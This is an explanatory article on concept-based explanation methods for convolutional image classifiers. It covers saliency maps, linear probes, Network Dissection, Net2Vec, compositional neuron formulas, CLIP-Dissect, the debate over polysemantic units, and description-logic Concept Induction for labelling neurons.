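# Concept-based explanation of convolutional image classifiers and its relation to probing

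## What is a concept-based explanation?

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for describing what an image classifier does in terms that people use, such as "striped", "wheel" or "contains a door", instead of in terms of pixels. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers developed most of these methods for one type of classifier, the convolutional neural network. Such a network learns millions of numerical weights during training instead of following hand-written rules, and it may give right answers for poor reasons. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that some networks that read medical scans have relied on chest tubes or on the markers of portable X-ray machines instead of signs of disease. A doctor who learned that the diagnosis depended on "chest tube" would see the problem at once,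 but could not find it by looking at the weights.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. ResNet-50, a much-studied classifier introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), takes 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers each (red, green and blue), about 150,000 numbers in all. Its first convolutional layer slides 64 filters across this grid, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 weights. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products, rescales the sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The result is large wherever the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant.

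Each filter thus produces its own grid of numbers, called an activation map. Later layers apply their filters to the stack of maps from the previous layer, so a number deep in the network depends on a large area of the image and on combinations of simpler patterns. In ResNet-50, the maps get smaller and more numerous, from 64 maps of 112 × 112 to 2,048 maps of 7 × 7. The network then averages each of these final maps into a single number, and a last layer turns the averages into scores for 1,000 classes. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

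A layer's *activations* are the numbers it produces for one image. A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer (one filter and the map it produces) or one neuron of a dense layer, where every output depends on every input. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units with 49 activations each.

To study a layer, researchers split the network in two at that layer. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, call the part up to the cut the *encoder* and the rest the *head*. The network is then f(x) = h(g(x)), where the encoder g maps the image x to activations z and the head h maps z to class scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same decomposition with different names. If the cut comes after the averaging step in ResNet-50, the head computes the score for class k as a weighted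 sum, wₖ · z + bₖ. If the cut comes earlier, the head still contains convolutional layers, and it is much harder to predict how a change in z affects the scores.

### What a heat map leaves open

The most familiar explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, also known as saliency maps, which assign each pixel an importance for a chosen class. The simplest kind uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, weights each activation map in a late layer by the average derivative of the class score with respect to that map's values. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

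Suppose the heat map for a photograph of a zebra highlights the flank. The flank is striped, black and white, and furry, and it has the outline of a horse's body. A network that depended on any one of these features could produce the same map. Heat maps are often said to show "where" a model looks but not "what" it sees there, as in *CRAFT* (2022). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a picture of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), the Grad-CAM maps for photographs of faces are so similar that a viewer can hardly tell whether the network had learned "beard", "lipstick" or "suit".

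Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, observed that the viewer has to supply the missing property. Viewers do this badly, as an experiment by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* showed. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in them, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether they relied on the caption or the rest of the image. Fifty people saw heat maps from these networks and rated the importance of each. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

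The highlighted region also may not have affected the network's decision. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 is chance. Yet five heat-map methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever version the network had trained on. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while its correlation with the class in training explained at most 3%.

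Some of this highlighting could be accurate, because a network trained with evenly spread watermarks may have to detect them to cancel their effect on the animal underneath. But the networks trained without watermarks had learned no such correction, and their maps highlighted the watermark even more strongly. Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous structure in the test image affects these maps more than anything the network learned. They tested five methods at default settings, so other heat maps may do better.

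### Concepts, vocabularies and probe datasets

A *concept* is a property of an image that a person can name or show by examples. The network has an output for the class "zebra" but usually none for the concept "striped", and the explainer wants to know how stripes relate to the zebra score. Kim and colleagues define "striped" by collecting pictures of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data. In one of their tests, about 30 pictures per concept, found with a search engine, were enough.

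The literature often uses the word "concept" more loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), also counts clusters of similar images that a network forms without human labels, and prototypes, which are typical training images or parts of them. These meet the stricter definition once a person can say what the members have in common.

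A *concept vocabulary* is the set of concepts that an explanation may use, for instance {striped, dotted, furry, grass}. A *probe dataset* is a collection of images, labelled with those concepts, that an investigator passes through the trained network to explain it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a well-known example, Broden, from several older collections in *Network Dissection*. It has labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them at the pixel level. An explanation can use only the concepts in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "dotted" and "zigzagged" but lacks "striped", no method can report stripes for the zebra, and at best it can report a similar concept.

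Some explanations join concepts with the logical connectives "and", "or" and "not". "A and B" holds when both concepts are present, "A or B" when at least one is, and "not A" when A is absent. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) gives the example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A muddy river satisfies this formula, while a blue lake fails because it is blue and a brown field fails because it has neither water nor river. If the brackets were moved to give "water OR (river AND NOT blue)", the blue lake would satisfy the formula.

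Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, so several newer methods use a vision-language model to get their concepts from words. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known such model, CLIP. It was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that its image and text encoders place matching pairs close together in a shared space. A program can then score how well the word "striped" fits an image by computing the cosine of the angle between their vectors, without labelled examples of stripes.

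### Four questions about a concept

People who ask whether a network "knows about" stripes may have any of four questions in mind, and each calls for a different experiment.

- **What does a unit respond to?** The investigator looks for a unit whose activations are high on stripes and low elsewhere.
- **Is the concept decodable from a layer?** The investigator trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts "striped" from the layer's activations while the network itself stays fixed, and checks it on new pictures.
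- **Is the concept used in the prediction?** The investigator changes the activations so that the stripes are gone, and sees whether the prediction changes.
- **Which combination of concepts is enough for the prediction?** The investigator keeps some concepts, removes the others, and sees whether the network still answers "zebra".

A toy network shows how far the answers can come apart. Suppose the chosen layer has four units. Stripes (s), a horse-like shape (h) and grass (g) are each either present, with value 1, or absent, with value 0. Brightness (b) runs from 0 to 3. The activations are

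u₁ = s + b,  u₂ = s + 3 − b,  u₃ = h,  u₄ = g

and the head computes the zebra score u₁ + u₂ + 2u₃, with the answer "zebra" whenever the score exceeds 6. Substituting the activations gives a score of 3 + 2s + 2h.

| Concept | Does a single unit track it? | Decodable? | Used for "zebra"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped | no, u₁ and u₂ mix it with brightness | yes, from u₁ + u₂ | yes |
| horse-shaped | yes, u₃ | yes | yes |
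| grass | yes, u₄ | yes | no |
| bright | no | yes, from u₁ − u₂ | no |

A probe would detect grass perfectly, and grass has its own unit, but the head gives that unit no weight. Stripes have no unit of their own, yet removing them from a zebra picture lowers its score from 7 to 5, and the picture loses its label. Stripes or the horse-like shape alone gives a score of 5, which is not enough for the label, but the two together are enough regardless of the grass and the light.

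The toy example also shows the difference between use and *sensitivity*, which is how much a score rises when a concept grows slightly stronger. The zebra score is sensitive to stripes in every image, including one with no horse-like shape. In that image, even full stripes raise the score only from 3 to 5, and the answer stays the same. Canizales and colleagues raise this point against methods that measure only sensitivity, because these methods don't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for the output. Lee and colleagues report a similar objection to probes, that a probe may pick up a correlation between activations and a concept that the network never uses. In a real network, we can't read the answers off a formula, so each of the four needs its own evidence.

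### Explaining a finished network or building concepts in

All four questions concern a network that already exists. Methods that answer them are *post-hoc*, meaning they study the trained network without changing it. Other methods, which Gupta and Narayanan (2024) call *ante-hoc* in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, build the concepts in from the start. An example is the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that predicts concepts first and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In the running example of Poeta and colleagues, a bird classifier, a post-hoc method tests how a species relates to beak shape or wing colour in an existing model. An ante-hoc method requires one of a new model's layers to output such concepts, so that the model must base its decision on them.

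Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by construction. On this argument, a post-hoc explanation cannot agree with the network everywhere, because it would then be the same function and the network would be unnecessary. The share of cases where the two agree is the explanation's *fidelity*, and at 90% fidelity one explanation in ten is wrong. Even an explanation with high fidelity may be misleading. In Rudin's hypothetical example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the predictions, although the model never receives race as an input.

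Kim and colleagues reply, in effect, that someone who already has an accurate network may not want to replace it. Post-hoc methods also let the user choose new concepts at any time, while a designer who builds concepts into a model must choose them before training and usually needs training images labelled with them. Even then, the model is not fully transparent, because it still uses a deep network to get from pixels to concepts, and the four questions still apply to that network.

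### Beginnings, 2016 to 2018

The main post-hoc methods appeared within about a year. In October 2016 Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes, trained on successive layers of image classifiers to measure how easily the classes could be told apart at each depth. In April 2017 Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, which compares each unit's activation map with the labelled regions in the Broden dataset. In November 2017 Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which uses a user's example pictures to find a direction in a layer's activation space and measures whether a small step along it would raise a class score. They cited both earlier works in support of the idea that simple linear classifiers can find meaningful directions in a network. In 2018 Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi added Net2Vec, which connected the study of single units with the study of directions by representing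 a concept as a weighted combination of many units.

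## Do single units respond to single concepts?

The simplest link between a network and a concept would be a unit that is active wherever the concept appears and nowhere else. Researchers used to look for such units by inspecting the images that activated each unit most strongly. Network Dissection replaced this inspection with a measurement that needs no human judgement once the images are labelled.

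### Network Dissection step by step

The method depends on Broden, which contains over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, from 11 colours to 584 kinds of object. Examples are unevenly spread. A colour appears in about 59,000 images on average, but a type of scene, such as a street, in only 38. For most objects, parts and materials, people outlined the region that the concept occupies, and this region is the concept's *mask*. Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if its only job were to reproduce one of these masks, and score how well it does so:

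1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks. The maps are coarse, so the method fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. These form the unit's own mask.
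5. Compare the unit's mask M with each concept's mask L by *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

The sums in step 5 run over the whole dataset before the division, so each unit-concept pair gets a single score. They leave out images with no labels in the concept's category. For example, an image with no part labels does not lower a unit's score for "wheel".

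Suppose a small probe dataset has ten images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 100,000 pixels in all. After thresholding, the unit's mask covers about 500 of them.

| Concept | Pixels in concept mask | Pixels in both masks | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 900 | 300 | 1,100 | 0.27 |
| car | 8,000 | 450 | 8,050 | 0.06 |
| black | 20,000 | 400 | 20,100 | 0.02 |

The unit gets the label "wheel", although more of its mask lies on cars (450 pixels) than on wheels (300). "Car" scores lower because the unit is inactive over most of each car. "Car" still passes the cut-off, but the method reports only the best match.

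An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is loose, since two masks of the same size need to share only one pixel in thirteen to reach it. But a unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the dataset, so a colour that fills more than an eighth of all pixels cannot reach 0.04 even if the unit fires only on that colour. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cut-offs change the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks. The counts are therefore better suited to comparing networks than to measuring what share of a network's units are detectors.

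### What the labels show at different depths

Bau and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers. Colours and textures dominated the labels in the first two layers, and more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene consists of many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

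To check the labels, the researchers showed people 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They included only units that people had already agreed on a description for. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has too few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. In the fourth layer, the method labelled one unit "chequered" where people had written "windows", and another "crosswalk" where they had written "horizontal lines".

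### Rotating the activation space

A labelled unit might match its concept only by coincidence. With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, perhaps any direction in activation space would match one of them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units respond to single concepts by rotating the activation space. They replaced the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes with 256 random mixtures of those units, z′ = Qz, where Q is a random rotation matrix. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by applying Qᵀ first, so the rotated network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

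Suppose one unit tracks a horse-like shape, h, and another tracks grass, g. Rotating them by 45° gives two new units, (h + g)/√2 and (g − h)/√2. Neither new unit tracks a single concept, but adding them still recovers g, and subtracting the second from the first recovers h, up to a scale factor.

Rotating the layer reduced the number of concepts it matched by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. The number should have stayed about the same if all directions matched concepts equally well. The extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than expected of an arbitrary set of axes.

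This is good evidence that training tends to align units with concepts. The rotation left the network's accuracy unchanged, so a network can perform just as well without that alignment. But the experiment compared units only with random directions, and a direction chosen to fit a concept might match it much better than any single unit does.

### Concepts spread over several units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for directions in a layer's activation space that represent concepts. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network may need to make sense of a complex scene, so combinations of units must represent at least some concepts.

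For each concept, Net2Vec learns one weight per unit. It thresholds the activation maps as Network Dissection does, so that every unit is either on or off at each position, and adds up the weights of the units that are on. It predicts the concept wherever this sum is positive. Using a single unit is the special case in which all other weights are zero. A second version predicts whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. It averages each activation map, takes a weighted sum of the averages, and adds a constant. In the toy network, where u₁ + u₂ shows whether stripes are present, weights of 1 on both units and a constant of −4 give 1 with stripes and −1 without.

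Fong and Vedaldi trained these weights on one part of Broden and tested them on another, mostly with an AlexNet trained to recognise objects. In the fifth layer, the weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit at outlining 76% of the concepts and at detecting 88%. Most of the remaining concepts had very few training examples or occupied less than 1% of the image, which made the learned weights unreliable. These failures are therefore poor evidence that one unit represented the whole concept.

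The number of units needed varied by type of concept. When the researchers kept only the units with the largest weights and retrained, outlining concepts worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detecting a concept took more units in most categories, but going beyond 50 helped little.

Single units also matched several concepts. One unit in the fifth layer was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts, although some sharing was inevitable because there were more than ten concepts for every unit in that layer.

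Fong and Vedaldi also warn against judging a unit by the images that activate it most. For many pictures of dogs, the best "dog" unit had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. The images that activated it most all looked convincing, but they showed little about how it responded to ordinary pictures of dogs. The learned combinations of units gave recognisable outlines even for most of the dog pictures on which they did relatively badly.

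The weights for a concept form a vector, and similar concepts tend to have similar vectors. Which vectors are closest depends on the training task. When the weights were trained to outline concepts, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse". When they were trained to detect concepts, the nearest were "muzzle" and "paw", which appear in the same pictures as dogs. A concept's vector therefore reflects both the network and the task the investigator chose.

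### Describing a unit with a formula

If a unit responds to several things, a longer description might still cover them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the masks and the IoU score of Network Dissection but replaced the single label with a formula built from "and", "or" and "not".

They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on scenes. The 1,105 available concepts can fill a three-slot formula in over a billion ways, so the program cannot try them all. It uses *beam search* instead. It keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with every concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a length of ten concepts.

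One unit had the label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and one of ten raised it to 0.17. The longer formulas showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Over all 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this rise is automatic, because a higher limit gives the search more formulas to choose from. An average of 0.099 is still low, so the formulas leave much of the units' behaviour unexplained.

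Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged whether the concepts in each formula belonged together. They judged the combination meaningful in 69% of units. The other 31% were *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Among the meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose terms seemed unrelated but shared a visible feature. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" picks out vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Another ten units responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

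The formulas also helped Mu and Andreas build misleading images. The layer feeds directly into the class scores, so the weight between a unit and a class gives the unit's contribution to that class. The unit for water that is not blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same scenes made the same mistake. Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though not consistently in the other networks.

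These pictures are stronger evidence than a high IoU, because the formula predicted how the network would err. However, they are hand-picked, and editing an image changes many units at once, so they do not isolate the effect of the unit the formula describes. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their explanations as causal proof, and against inferring that a concept missing from every formula is missing from the network.

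Later work addressed two limits of the search. The formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divided the activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each (*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, 2023). Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it may discard a concept that scores poorly alone but well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU.

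### Labels from a word list

All of these methods need labelled images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for them by letting CLIP judge which words fit which images. Their method takes any collection of unlabelled images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common English ones, and works in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well every word fits every image. Each word then has a list of scores, one per image.
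2. Pass the same images through the network under study and average the unit's activation map for each, which gives the unit a list of the same length.
3. Label the unit with the word whose list best matches the unit's list.

The results depend heavily on the similarity measure used in the last step. The cosine between the two lists works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng instead use a score of the form log p(word | the unit's most active images) − λ log p(word). The first term raises the score of words that fit the unit's most active images. The second lowers it for words that fit almost any image, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. In their preferred version, an image can belong partly to the "most active" set, which avoids a sharp cut-off.

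Each unit in the output layer stands for a known class, so its description can be checked against the class name. When both methods used Broden's images and vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of 267 output units in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. The evidence for hidden units is weaker because they have no official label to check against, but CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen hidden units on average. The method took only four minutes to label all the units in five layers of ResNet-50.

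Output units are an easy test, because training forces each of them to respond to one class. Even for these units, CLIP-Dissect's labels depended on the word list. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close the chosen words were in meaning to the true class names, with 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.42 with Broden's vocabulary, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.97 with the class names. CLIP-Dissect also averages each activation map, which discards the information masks provide about where in the image the unit was active. A unit for wheels and a unit for cars can therefore look much alike, and the method sometimes gives a unit a label that is too high-level. It also always returns a word, even for a unit that matches no clear concept.

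### Units that mix unrelated concepts

The main objection to explaining a network unit by unit is that some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. If a unit responds to both igloos and clean rooms, any single label for it is wrong part of the time. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), in which one unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

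The usual explanation for why one unit responds to several concepts was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than units represents each concept as a pattern over many units, even though this causes some interference between them. If so, the concepts that share a unit can be unrelated. Many researchers therefore stopped studying individual units and trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixed concepts into cleaner features.

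*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to describe the original examples. When the field first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of those units easy to interpret. The result broadly held across a 300-fold range of network sizes. Units in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate units for particular kinds. Under superposition, one would expect small networks to pack unrelated concepts together.

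Cammarata also reinterprets the famous unit as responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Broden has no category for shapes, so a compositional explanation could only describe such a unit as something like "cat OR car", and an investigator would probably count it as polysemantic. The formula for vertical rails shows the same problem. Some of the 31% of units that Mu and Andreas counted as polysemantic may therefore only seem so because the vocabulary lacks the right concepts, but nobody has re-examined them to find out how many.

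This part of the 2026 debate bears most directly on image classifiers, but its evidence comes from one family of networks and largely from one researcher's inspection of them. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in the news report, considers it little more than a hunch. Improvements in training do not always make units clearer. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. They suspected that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily. Someone explaining an existing classifier cannot assume that its units are as clear as those of a retrained InceptionV1.

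The other recent evidence concerns language models. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a related model had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, but that some were genuinely polysemantic. They add that whether a neuron is judged polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept.

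In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

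That figure does not apply to convolutional networks, whose units produce a map for each image instead of one number for each piece of text. The approach could still work, since the weights from a late layer to the class scores show which classes each unit promotes. But a unit with a consistent output can still cause errors. The unit that responds to igloos promotes "clean room" even when the image does not show one, which causes the network to misclassify the corridor.

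Even if every unit responded to only one concept, representing a concept could still take many units. In Cammarata's larger networks, units for particular kinds of car replace a broad car unit, so an investigator has to combine them to find "car".

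## How can logic label what a unit detects?

In Mu and Andreas's formulas, "car" and "vehicle" are separate labels, so the search cannot use the fact that every car is a vehicle. An *ontology* supplies such facts in a formal hierarchy of classes and their relations that a program can reason over. *Concept Induction* searches for a logical description, written in an ontology's terms, that fits one set of examples and excludes another. Since 2023, Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues, mostly at Kansas State University, have used it to label the units of image classifiers.

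### Class expressions and coverage

People write ontologies in a *description logic*, a formal language for describing individuals, classes and roles. An individual is a particular thing, such as one photograph or one bed in it. A class is a set of individuals, such as Bed, and a role is a relation between individuals, such as imageContains. Suppose an ontology includes the facts that every bed is a piece of furniture and that photograph 17 contains a bed. A program called a *reasoner* can then derive that photograph 17 contains furniture, even though nobody labeled the photograph "furniture".

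A *class expression* builds a new class out of existing ones. The symbols ⊓, ⊔ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", and ∃R.C covers everything that has the relation R to at least one member of C. For example, ∃imageContains.Furniture covers every image that contains a bed, a table or any other furniture.

The position of the brackets affects what a logical expression means. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) includes the expression ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed). Read strictly, it covers images containing a single object that is both a table and a bed. But the researchers read it as "a table and a bed are present", and they treat double labels the same way in their later experiments.

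Concept Induction takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and an ontology K as background knowledge. It looks for a class expression E such that K implies that every positive example belongs to E and does not imply this for any negative example. A perfect expression often does not exist, so the program ranks imperfect ones by their *coverage*:

coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

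Z₁ contains the positives that E covers, and Z₂ contains the negatives that it leaves out. With 10 positives and 190 negatives, an expression that covers 8 positives and 2 negatives has a coverage of (8 + 188)/200 = 0.98. An expression that covers no images would still get 190/200 = 0.95, so a high coverage is weak evidence for a label when negatives far outnumber positives.

### Why ECII replaced DL-Learner

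The established program for Concept Induction, DL-Learner, starts from a general expression and refines it step by step. It calls a reasoner for every candidate, which is slow when the ontology is large. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) introduced a faster program, ECII, which calls the reasoner only once, to list the classes that each object belongs to. ECII then assembles short expressions from these classes and scores them by counting members of sets.

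ECII is faster than DL-Learner but can be less accurate. On an ontology of 7,300 logical statements about scene photographs, DL-Learner took 983 seconds on average and found expressions with an accuracy of 1.0, while ECII took 21 seconds and averaged an accuracy of 0.67. On a larger ontology of about 12,000 statements, Sarker and Hitzler stopped DL-Learner after 75 minutes, when it had found only "the image contains something", which had an accuracy of 0.375. ECII reached 0.94 in 51 seconds.

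The ontology for labelling units is far larger, a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia, and each unit needs a separate run. DL-Learner could not handle a task of this size, so Dalal and Hitzler's group used ECII, even though it might miss the best expression.

### From hypothesis to test: neuron 1

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) report the main experiment in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They trained a ResNet50V2, a revised form of ResNet-50, to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as "kitchen", "highway" and "skyscraper". It classified 86% of the validation images correctly. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have marked the objects in each scene. The researchers used these object labels only for the explanation, not to train the network.

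They studied the 64 neurons in the dense layer just before the output. They passed 1,370 photographs through the network and linked the objects in each to Wikipedia classes with exactly the same name. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative examples were images that produced at most 20%. Fourteen neurons never activated, and ECII produced a label for each of the other 50.

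*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the experiment, reports a maximum activation of 10.90 for neuron 1. The neuron's positive images therefore had activations of at least 8.72, and its negative images had activations of at most 2.18. ECII's best expression was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

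Dalal and colleagues treated this label as a hypothesis and tested it on new pictures. They collected 233 pictures by searching Google Images for "cross_walk" and used 186 of them for a first check. Neuron 1 was active on 165 of these *target images*, or 88.7%. It was also active on 28.9% of the pictures collected for the other neurons' labels. They called a label "confirmed" if the neuron was active on at least 80% of its target images, regardless of how often it was active on the other pictures.

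The remaining 47 crosswalk pictures were used for a statistical test. Neuron 1 was active on 43 of them, and its mean activation was 4.17, compared with 0.67 on the non-target pictures. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether the target pictures rank higher than expected by chance. For neuron 1, they did (z = −8.92, p < 0.00001).

### What "active" means

A confirmed label means that the neuron responded, however weakly, to at least 80% of the target images. Both accounts of the experiment describe a neuron as active when it reaches 80% of its maximum, but the reported activations are too low for that. If 43 of the 47 crosswalk pictures had reached that threshold, 8.72, the mean would be at least 7.98, but it was 4.17. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, a follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), gives the same or nearly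 the same rates for activation above zero.

This makes the rule much more lenient, as a selection of neurons shows:

| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Active on target images | Active on other images | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% | yes |
| 1 | cross_walk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | yes |
| 0 | building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% | yes |
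| 43 | central_reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | yes |
| 60 | paper_towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% | no |

Neuron 43 is active on most pictures of any kind, so its activity is little evidence of a central reservation, the strip that divides a motorway. It still passed the Mann–Whitney test because it was, on average, about twice as active on its target images. Passing the test shows that activations tend to be higher with the concept than without it, a much weaker property than responding only to that concept. Of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels, only neuron 0 failed the test.

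Coverage did not predict which labels would be confirmed on new pictures. It exceeded 0.96 for all 50 neurons, including neuron 60, which responded to none of its target images. Testing on new pictures was therefore essential, and it is the strongest part of the method's design.

The pictures are an imperfect standard because the search term determines which ones count as target images. In the first experiments of the series, Dalal and colleagues found that searching for "edifice" returned pictures of a model of wristwatch. A picture found with "road, car" may also show a crosswalk, so some of neuron 1's apparent false alarms could be correct.

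### Reading a concept off a neuron

Someone using the labels has to reason in the opposite direction, from an active neuron to the content of the image. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 photographs show a crosswalk. At the measured rates, neuron 1 would be active on about 44 of these and about 275 of the other 950, so only about one in seven of the photographs that activate it would show a crosswalk.

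The follow-up study proposes attaching the non-target rate to each label as an "error margin", and treats that rate as the chance that a detection is wrong. In the example, however, the non-target rate is 29%, but 86% of the detections are wrong, because pictures without a crosswalk are much more common than pictures with one.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms. For neuron 1, Dalal and colleagues found that the non-target rate fell from 28% for any activation to 6.8% above a fifth of the maximum and 1.5% above two fifths. They give no target rates for these thresholds, but the higher threshold would miss more than half of the 47 held-out crosswalk pictures, because their median activation was 4.13 and two fifths of the maximum, 10.90, is 4.36.

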